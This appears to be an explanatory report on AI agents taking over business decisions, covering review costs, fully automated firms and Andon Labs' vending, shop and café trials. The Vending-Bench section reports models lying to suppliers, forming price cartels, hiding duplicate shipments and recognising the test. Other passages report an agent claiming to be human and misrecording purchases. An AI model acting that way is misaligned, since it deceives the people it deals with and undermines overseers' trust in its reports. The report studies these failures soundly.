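The rule uses the average loss from an error, which a firm may badly misjudge if large losses are rare. Suppose a typical mistake costs $500, but one in a thousand lets in a contaminated ingredient and costs $5 million. The average mistake costs about $5,500, so a $20 review is worthwhile. But if 10,000 unreviewed orders contain 200 mistakes, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them lets in a contaminated ingredient. The firm would then estimate the average loss at $500 from its records and drop approval.

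Hadfield and Koh warn that when firms use copies of the same agent, the copies may make the same mistakes, which would not average out across many decisions. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall in share prices that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders with $1,500 at stake in each, all below the line. If its errors are independent, about 20 orders go wrong and the firm loses $30,000. If instead there is a 2 percent chance that a single flaw ruins every order, the average loss is still $30,000, but the firm will lose either nothing or $1.5 million. Approving every order would cost $20,000. Checking ten would cost $200 and probably reveal the flaw. For this kind of risk, checking samples and limiting how much an agent can commit before someone looks makes more sense than approving each decision.

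The rule is least useful when nobody can tell a good decision from a bad one. In that case, the firm should compare AI with a person doing the whole job. Suppose AI makes the wrong choice in 20 percent of senior hires, and a reviewer reading its recommendations can only reduce this to 19.9 percent. Paying $20 for approval is then worthwhile only if more than $20,000 is at stake. But if a manager who does the interviews herself costs $300 and makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time, she is a better option than AI for any hire with more than $2,000 at stake.

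### When checking becomes the scarce resource

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the AI economy around the difficulty of checking. As computing power and recorded knowledge grow, they argue, it becomes ever cheaper to have AI do a task. Checking the result still takes human time:

cost of checking = reviewer's wage × delay before the result is clear / reviewer's experience

The result of a decision can take milliseconds to appear, as with an error in a computer program, or years, as with an investment in a start-up. A longer delay raises the cost of checking the decision because someone has to answer for it until the result is clear. Experienced reviewers can often tell early how a decision will turn out, but they earn more, and checking costs more if their pay rises faster with experience than their speed does.

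Comparing the cost of automating a task with a worker's wage, and the cost of checking it with what the firm is willing to pay, gives four zones. The management examples here are only illustrations:

| | Cheap enough to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone": reordering packaging | "Runaway risk zone": choosing which products to develop |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Human artisan zone": persuading an angry supplier to resume deliveries | "Pure tacit zone": building trust with a partner over a decade |

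As AI gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top row. The ones that are too expensive to check move into the runaway risk zone, where Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI anyway if someone else bears part of the losses.

They also expect good reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over the junior work. In the model, experience eventually settles at a level proportional to how much people practice. If AI takes over half of the practice and nothing replaces it, experience halves and the cost of checking doubles. Reviewers' corrections also provide data for automating their own jobs.

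Firms could use AI to check AI, but the two systems may miss the same errors. In the earlier example of a firm with a 2 percent error rate, a person catches half of the errors that reach her. If the firm believes that an AI checker also catches half, it will raise its threshold for human approval from $2,000 to $4,000. But if the checker actually catches only one error in ten, the threshold should be about $2,200. The firm would then wrongly drop human approval for decisions between about $2,200 and $4,000, and because the checker misses most errors, its reports would not alert the firm to the mistake.

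This answers part of the debate about judgement, because a manager who can recognise a good decision may still be unable to review the work of a hundred agents. But the conclusion that human checking stays scarce follows partly from a definition. Once a machine can perform a check reliably, as with a software test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as ordinary work that AI can do. The checking that remains is therefore human by definition, and their equations can't show how much of it there will be. They also describe ways to expand human checking, such as training people on simulated cases and keeping records that reveal mistakes sooner.

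### The case for a firm run entirely by AI

If checking is the bottleneck, a firm could try to operate without people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines such a company in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), assuming AI that can do basically anything a person can. He was 25 percent sure that his description was roughly right.

Patel's argument depends on AI managers being digital rather than on their being clever. A firm today can't duplicate its best manager, but if she were an AI system, it could make as many copies of her, with all her skills and unwritten knowledge, as it could pay for the computing power to run. Patel suggests that copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation according to a single strategy.

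The copies could also pool what they learned. A human chief executive sees a company through summaries that lose detail at each layer of management. In Patel's firm, a central AI would absorb what every copy had seen and send out new copies with that knowledge. Spending $100 billion a year on computing power for this central AI might be justified, because a single good strategic decision could be worth billions. If one firm worked unusually well, its owners could copy the whole organisation, which is impossible with a company made of people.

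### Local knowledge, conflicting goals and owners

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words, so the people who have it should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens this classic objection to central control because it can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and can process far more data than any group of managers.

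They give a condition under which central control is certainly more efficient. Suppose a chain has 100 stores, and a store manager could achieve half as much alone as with headquarters' support. To meet this condition, coordination has to make her efforts about three times as productive if headquarters can keep track of only 50 stores, or about one and a half times as productive if it can keep track of all 100.

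Some firms centralised decisions with software much simpler than today's AI. In the 1980s, a system at the cookie chain Mrs. Fields told each store when to mix dough, call in extra staff and give away samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." But cookie sales are frequent and easy to count. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data and in reading faces and voices, though they expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy.

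Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters also has unwritten knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner who pays a franchise for that knowledge might get it from AI instead and go independent. AI can therefore make knowledge easier to move either to headquarters or away from it.

Patel also argues that copies of one manager would not work against each other or against the company, as employees sometimes do. Hadfield and Koh agree that developers could design AI agents not to shirk. But identical agents can still have conflicting targets. If one copy has to cut packaging costs and another has to reduce breakages, they will choose different boxes. Colleagues often settle such conflicts through informal give and take, because they expect to need each other's help later. Developers typically train agents on narrow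 goals, such as the number of customers served, and Hadfield and Koh treat reproducing this give and take among agents as an unsolved problem. A company that replaces its managers with copies of the best one also copies her blind spots and loses the colleagues who might have noticed them.

A central AI could settle these disputes, but only if it knew what the owners wanted. Bohnsack and de Wet (2025), in *AI is the Strategy*, compare a highly automated business to a self-driving car, in which someone still chooses the destination. Telling the AI to make money wouldn't be enough, because owners may disagree about how much risk to take, when they want the money and what they would refuse to do for it. Hadfield and Koh add that training doesn't reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intended, so it might not do what the owners meant even if their instructions were clear. The next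 section describes trials in which agents had to run shops and simulated firms with only a general goal.

Patel acknowledges a related weakness, which is that AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know no more than they do now. Owners could still judge the firm by its profits, which he thinks would remain the essential test of its internal plans. But profits arrive late, which makes them a costly way to check a decision by the measure of Catalini and colleagues.

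### Would firms grow or shrink?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using markets is costly. A firm does a piece of work itself when managing it costs less than finding an outside supplier, agreeing a contract and enforcing it. AI could reduce both kinds of cost, so its effect on the size of firms isn't obvious.

Suppose a specialist charges $1,000 to design a product's packaging, and finding and managing the specialist costs another $300. The firm could do the design in-house for $1,100 plus $150 for supervision, so it keeps the work, at $1,250 instead of $1,300. If AI cuts both the $300 and the $150 by 80 percent, hiring the specialist costs $1,060 and doing the work in-house costs $1,130, so the firm outsources the design and shrinks. If AI also lets the firm match the specialist's skill and produce the design for $1,000, the in-house cost falls to $1,030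 and the firm takes the work back.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, focus on the market side. They expect AI agents to make searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. *Redrawing the AI Map* identifies another cost of buying from outside, since the firm may still be responsible for work it didn't control. If checking the outside design cost another $100, the firm in the example would do the work itself, even without the specialist's skill. According to *The Headless Firm* (2026), the speed at which knowledge goes out of date also influences how firms organise themselves.

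*Structural Dissolution* (2026) argues, more radically, that the choice between firm and market disappears if a computer system does the coordinating. This seems to go too far, because two companies that use the same system still have different owners, who will disagree about who should pay for a failed order.

Hadfield and Koh see reasons for firms to become much larger. Slow communication and the need to monitor staff have limited the size of firms, and neither limit seems to apply to AI agents in the same way. They describe a model in which falling coordination costs have little effect at first, then suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giants active in many industries. Earlier information technology gives this view some support. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that single-store businesses' share of US retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third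 between 1977 and 2007, as chains such as Walmart used computers to manage stock centrally. But large chains also had other advantages, such as greater power to bargain with manufacturers.

Goldfarb expects AI to help small firms too. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation challenge, and notes that platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools that only large companies used to have. The benefit to small firms depends on many people having access to good AI at competitive prices.

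Both predictions could come true, because a firm can have large sales and very few staff. Catalini and colleagues think some firms may shrink to a single director with many AI agents and few middle managers. Bohnsack and de Wet report that in March 2025 the chief executive of Swan AI, an Israeli start-up with three founders and more than twenty AI agents, announced a goal of reaching $30 million in yearly recurring revenue without hiring anyone. Chatterji and colleagues doubt that such a firm could keep its profits for long, since competitors could build the same kind of organisation just as cheaply.

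## What happened when AI systems were put in charge of shops and simulated firms

Since 2025, AI agents have run vending machines, a shop and a café with few instructions beyond making a profit. By late 2026, the best agents made money in simulations, and the vending machines in Anthropic's offices had mostly stopped losing money. The shop and the café had not yet made a profit. Andon Labs, a small start-up in San Francisco, ran or helped to run all of these trials.

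### How a simulated business works

In a simulated-business test, an AI agent makes every decision for a business over many simulated days, while software simulates the suppliers and customers. The score is the money left at the end. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the test ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent is told that only its final bank balance counts.

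The simulation is deliberately difficult. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent needs notes and reminders to track what it has done.

Getting low prices from suppliers matters more than setting retail prices cleverly. Suppose the machine sells ten cans a day at $2, and each can costs the agent $1, for a daily profit of $10. If the agent raises the retail price by 10 percent and sales fall by 15 percent, profit rises only to $10.20. If it negotiates a 10 percent lower price from its supplier instead, profit rises to $11. Andon Labs found that the most successful models were good at getting low prices and kept working at a steady rate throughout the year.

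### The scores

The newest detailed comparison is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September. Each score is an average over several runs:

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss on the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | +$15,015 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | +$13,928 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | +$10,682 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | +$10,037 |
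| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | +$8,735 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | +$4,922 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | −$465 |

These balances exclude the cost of running the AI. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead from about $1,100 to less than $400.

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model made about a quarter of that. The comparison is rough because Andon Labs calculated the human figure without having people take the test. If the estimate is right, a person could be worth hiring even though AI is much cheaper, because the extra $47,500 would pay for about 30 hours of work a week at $30 an hour.

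The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though a straight line through past scores is a weak basis for a forecast.

Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 earned less than either, although Fable 5 had led the Remote Labor Index in July. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model identified the scenario as a test and drew on details from the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and haggled weakly. Its low score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real business, where it would have less reason to treat everyone as fake.

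### Lies and price cartels

Some models made part of their money dishonestly. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received. That supplier matched the false price, which would save almost $1,300 a year at ten cans a day.

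GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and still had the highest score, so an agent can do well on this test without cheating.

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it continued to lie to suppliers.

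These agents had been told that only their bank balance mattered. They may also have guessed that their suppliers weren't real, and a model might lie less to real ones. Even so, most owners who ask for profit also want to avoid fraud, and they don't expect to have to say so.

### Project Vend: a fridge in an office

In the first live trial, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

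Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused to sell dangerous ones, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but resumed them within days. For part of two days, it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer.

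The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

A second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, when the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed many things at once:

- They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5.
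- They gave Claudius better tools, including customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost.
- They told it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything.
- They added an AI "CEO", named Seymour Cash, and another agent that designed and sold merchandise.

Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

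Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes and that the AI CEO, Seymour Cash, may have done more harm than good. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Seymour Cash arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which is a problem for any firm that hopes to use one AI to check another.

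People remained heavily involved. Claudius had the right to set prices, but it could not make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. People also stepped in when the agents were about to sign an onion contract of a kind that a 1958 US law forbids, and when Claudius offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs had meanwhile put similar machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 from seven machines, or about $2,000 each, before costs.

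### Andon Market: a shop with human staff

By 2026, Andon Labs considered running vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to its launch announcement (reproduced in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and watched the shop through security cameras.

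*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Luna first hired two full-time workers. Luna later hired a third. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and reports broken tools and doubts about strategy to what it calls "the Board".

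The shop opened in April 2026 and sold candles, books, prints and games. An early account, *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, reported revenue of only $2,000. The shop still hadn't made a profit in August. When a reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September, there were no customers and the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

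In August, Andon Market made headlines as the first business where an AI boss had fired a person. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

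Humans started this process and approved its outcome rather than delegating the decision. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* quotes Andon Labs admitting that Luna "needed a nudge from us". The difference between approval and delegation will matter for the laws on automated dismissal discussed later.

Luna also had little authority over its staff. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

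Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. That is some reassurance for people who expect AI managers to be harsh. But he also warned that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly, so this leniency may not last.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by Mona, an AI agent that used Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona had a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas made and served everything and received their instructions over Slack. The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

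By mid-May, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Andon Labs hoped that most of this spending was the one-off cost of opening. But the café was still unprofitable in November, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, which would have to average more than $20 each to match the early revenue of at least $200 a day. Revenue has therefore probably fallen since curious visitors stopped coming.

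On many days, the fees for running Mona equalled or exceeded the café's entire revenue. On those days the café could not have made a profit even if it had paid nothing for rent, coffee or staff. Cheaper AI would lower the fees, but it wouldn't bring in customers.

Andon Labs also runs *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own online businesses and try to sell to real customers. The fifteen businesses listed, which include a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes, had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 between them. Ten had sold nothing. New businesses usually lose money at first, so these early totals are weak evidence of how the businesses will eventually perform.

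### Which failures newer models have fixed

Memory loss caused some of the most expensive mistakes. The AI agent Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer take it into account.

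The best models have largely overcome this problem in simulation and show no decline over the year. It is harder to overcome in the shops, because saved notes help only if the agent searches for them. Luna had a searchable memory, but a person still had to tell it to look for the attendance policy.

Agents have become harder to talk into bad deals, though how much harder is unclear. Claudius gave away far less in its second phase. But when the *Wall Street Journal* put one of the machines in its newsroom, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot. In mid-2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to trick a newer agent, Vendo, into buying firearms, marijuana and edible insects. Lichtenberg reports that it refused them all, even when an editor produced a forged letter on hotel notepaper. These refusals are less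 impressive than they sound, because Claudius had also refused dangerous requests in 2025 but could be talked into discounts and free gifts.

Vendo did badly when many people wanted something at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event, with the goods arriving just in time. Petersson accepted that the agent was good at a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. This is a serious weakness in a manager, because much of the job is handling many requests at once.

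There is much less evidence about scheduling. Metodo Viral's *AI Opens Store and Hires Employees All by Itself* describes how Luna failed to organise the shifts for the day after the shop opened, then tried repeatedly and rapidly to fix them. Nobody has published a comparable test of a newer model in the same job.

Some of Mona's mistakes came from a lack of information about the café it was running. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. This is a small example of Hayek's point about local knowledge, since the agent lacked the baristas' knowledge of what the kitchen could do. The staff eventually displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the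 "Hall of Shame".

Strategy seems to be the hardest problem to fix. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, said that Luna could do each of the basic tasks of running a shop but perhaps lacked something "more strategic" needed to make a profit. Rising scores on Vending-Bench 2 don't show whether newer models have it, because the simulation gives the agent a machine, a location and customers who want snacks, and mainly tests whether it can buy and price those snacks well. Luna and the online businesses had to work out what people would want, and so far they have mostly guessed wrong.

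### Would a person have done better?

In June 2026, Petersson told Lichtenberg that the vending machine in Anthropic's office had done so well that he didn't "actually think humans can do much better". This is hard to reconcile with his company's estimate that a good human strategy would earn four times as much as the best model in the simulation.

Both could be true, because the office machine is an easier business. Its customers walk past every day, its suppliers aren't programmed to cheat, and people help with ordering and deliveries. Demand for snacks in one office is also limited, so even a brilliant manager might not earn much more. But nobody has published results for a person running the same machine. Anthropic itself concluded from the second phase that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

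The losses at the shop and the café are just as hard to interpret. Many new shops run by people lose money in their first year, and a human manager might also have struggled to sell candles and novels on that street. The agents were also not the best available. Luna still ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, after stronger models had come out. Novelty distorts the results in both directions, since some people visit a shop because an AI runs it and others visit to trick it.

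Andon Labs also has an interest in the outcome. It describes its business as building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" in Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, and Barmann calls Andon Market a marketing tool. A profitable agent would help the company sell its technology, but a failure such as having 120 eggs and no stove makes a better news story, so this interest doesn't obviously bias the company towards reporting success. It is more likely to report striking events than dull ones, which makes the anecdotes a poor guide to how often agents make ordinary mistakes.

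A fair test would give a person and an agent similar shops with the same rent and budget. Petersson suggests a cheaper test for large companies, in which an AI runs a "shadow copy" of the business to show where it fails. This would work well for decisions that a company can check against what happened, such as how much bread it needed. It would work less well for prices or new products, because customers can't respond to choices made only in the copy. Petersson guesses that AI could already run a vending company, and that it might be about two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care.

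## How many business decisions companies have handed over so far

Ordinary companies have given AI much less authority than Andon Labs gave its shop agents. About a quarter of US firms used AI in any part of their business by autumn 2026. In the surveys that come closest to measuring authority, only about one in ten business leaders say that AI makes decisions. The main exceptions are narrow decisions that come up thousands of times, such as setting petrol prices, and software already made some of these before AI agents existed.

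### Using AI and letting it decide

Most surveys measure only whether a firm uses AI, which is broader than delegating decisions to it. A purchasing manager uses AI if she asks a chatbot to summarise a supplier's accounts or to recommend one of five suppliers, but she delegates the decision only if she lets an agent place the order. Survey results are therefore at best an upper limit on delegation, and even that limit is unreliable because a manager may not think of the software that sets her prices as AI.

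The US Census Bureau asks employers every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The share that had rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the results reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Adoption slightly exceeded firms' own expectations. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20 and 23 percent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months.

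The Bureau has changed its question twice, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it then broadened the question. About 12 percent of the largest firms said yes to the narrower version in September 2025 and about 30 percent to the broader one by February 2026, so a chart that joins the two exaggerates the growth. In October 2026, following a presidential order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

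Large firms use AI the most. In the six surveys up to early October, an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine employees and 23.3 percent of firms with one to four.

The European average is similar. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports Eurostat's finding that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The share ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to 5.2 percent in Romania. The most common use was analysing written language, which usually informs a decision rather than making it.

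### Why one survey finds 18 percent and another 78

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note published by the Federal Reserve, compares three US surveys from late 2025. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) add more detail from the Census data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The results look contradictory:

| What the survey measured in late 2025 | Who answered | Result |
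|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in a business function | Employers, for the Census Bureau | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Employers, for the Census Bureau | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI at work | Individuals | 41% |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment | Executives, for the Atlanta Fed | 78% |

Weighting by employment counts a firm with 1,000 employees a hundred times as heavily as one with ten. Suppose nine firms with ten employees each don't use AI and one firm with 910 employees does. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, but 91 percent of employees work at a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers.

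Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main reason for the gap. But weighting raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points between it and the executives' figure. His other explanations may therefore matter more than he suggests. Executives may know about uses that the person filling in a government form doesn't. The Census question may still make people think only of substantial uses. Executives may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

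Estimates of AI use could also depend on which firms respond. About 117,000 businesses answered the Census Bureau's detailed AI questions, but they were only about 10 percent of those it approached. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries, partly through the Atlanta Fed's survey, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the US figure at 46.6 percent, based on what companies spend. Ramp sells payment services to businesses, and its customers may not be typical.

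In the Census data, two thirds of the firms that used AI did so only to help workers with their tasks. Of those that had replaced some tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Sales and marketing was the most common area, at 52 percent of firms using AI, followed by strategy and business development at 45 percent. Sourcing was among the least common, which is surprising because reordering standard goods is one of the easiest decisions to delegate. Perhaps many firms already reorder with simple stock software that they don't call AI.

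### What business leaders say about authority

Three surveys get closer to the question of who decides, and companies that sell AI products or advice paid for all of them.

Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide in July 2025. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that 6 percent of respondents fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes on their own, 43 percent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised or noncore work.

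The question was about trust, so the 6 percent figure doesn't measure how many companies have handed over decisions. Some of the 43 percent may well let agents act alone on routine matters, in which case the figure understates the delegation of small decisions. It could also overstate the delegation of large decisions, because a leader can trust an agent without having given it anything important to do.

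Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025) asked about authority more directly in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*. Their spring 2025 survey, which Boston Consulting Group sponsored, had 2,102 respondents in 116 countries. Ten percent agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organisation, and 35 percent expected this in three years. Fourteen percent said that AI worked independently of people, and 39 percent expected it to. The question didn't specify which decisions, so a company whose software approves refunds could give the same answer as one whose software chooses new products.

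The third survey is newer but mainly about expectations. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 501 US managers and executives between April and June 2026 for *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026). Sixty-one percent expected most of their AI agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with people providing oversight. That could describe an agent that reports after acting or one that has to wait for approval. Every organisation surveyed was already at least piloting agents, and more than half of the respondents had technology roles, so the result is weak evidence about the average firm.

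Deloitte's respondents were much less confident about the present. Only 15 percent had coordinated groups of agents working at scale across departments, and many of these used them for low-risk, low-return work. Seventy percent said they didn't feel able to trust and govern agents.

Sponsors can benefit from low numbers here as well as high ones. A finding that everyone wants agents but hardly anyone is ready helps a company that sells software for controlling agents or advice on reorganising around them, so Workato benefits as much from the 6 percent figure as it would from a much larger one.

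Other industry figures are even weaker evidence of how much authority companies have given AI. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* says that 57 percent of organisations use agents for multi-stage work, but a person could be approving every stage. The Next Web's *75% of C-suite leaders say agentic AI lives up to the hype* describes a poll in which 95 percent of executives said AI had moved beyond the pilot stage at their organisation. An organiser of AI conferences ran the poll at its own event, and 29 people answered.

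### What people delegate to Claude

Records of how people use AI avoid some of these problems because they show behaviour rather than opinions. Anthropic publishes such records for Claude in its Economic Index. One category is "directive" use, in which a person gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little further discussion. Anthropic (2026) found that directive use rose from 27 percent of conversations in the Claude app in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November.

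Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77 percent of this use followed automation patterns. Anthropic (2026) found that the automated share had dropped sharply by February 2026. Claude Code, a programming tool, had grown to a large part of the traffic by then, so the drop may reflect a different mix of uses rather than businesses taking back work they had delegated.

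These shares measure the delegation of tasks, whether or not those tasks involve decisions. A request to translate a contract counts as fully automated, but it leaves Claude almost nothing to decide. For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) therefore also rated how much was left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from one to five. Calculations and translations scored lowest, and websites, games and presentations scored highest.

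Claude had more autonomy overall in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat products, and about two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kind of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat products but a single human instruction in Claude Code. This supports Feng, McDonald and Zhang's argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability. However, a person can discard a bad blog post before anyone reads it, but can't do the same with an order already sent to a supplier.

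Two uses that come closer to business decisions, automated sales outreach and automated trading, each at least doubled their share of business use between November 2025 and February 2026. However, much of the trading category is advice, because it includes monitoring markets, proposing investments and informing traders.

Anthropic's experience shows why firms might stop requiring approval. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. Under the earlier rule for dropping approval,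 this waiting has become a large part of the cost of review. Anthropic's staff have responded partly by building tools to monitor the agents. Few other companies use AI nearly as much, so this is at most an early sign of what could happen elsewhere.

### Credit and insurance

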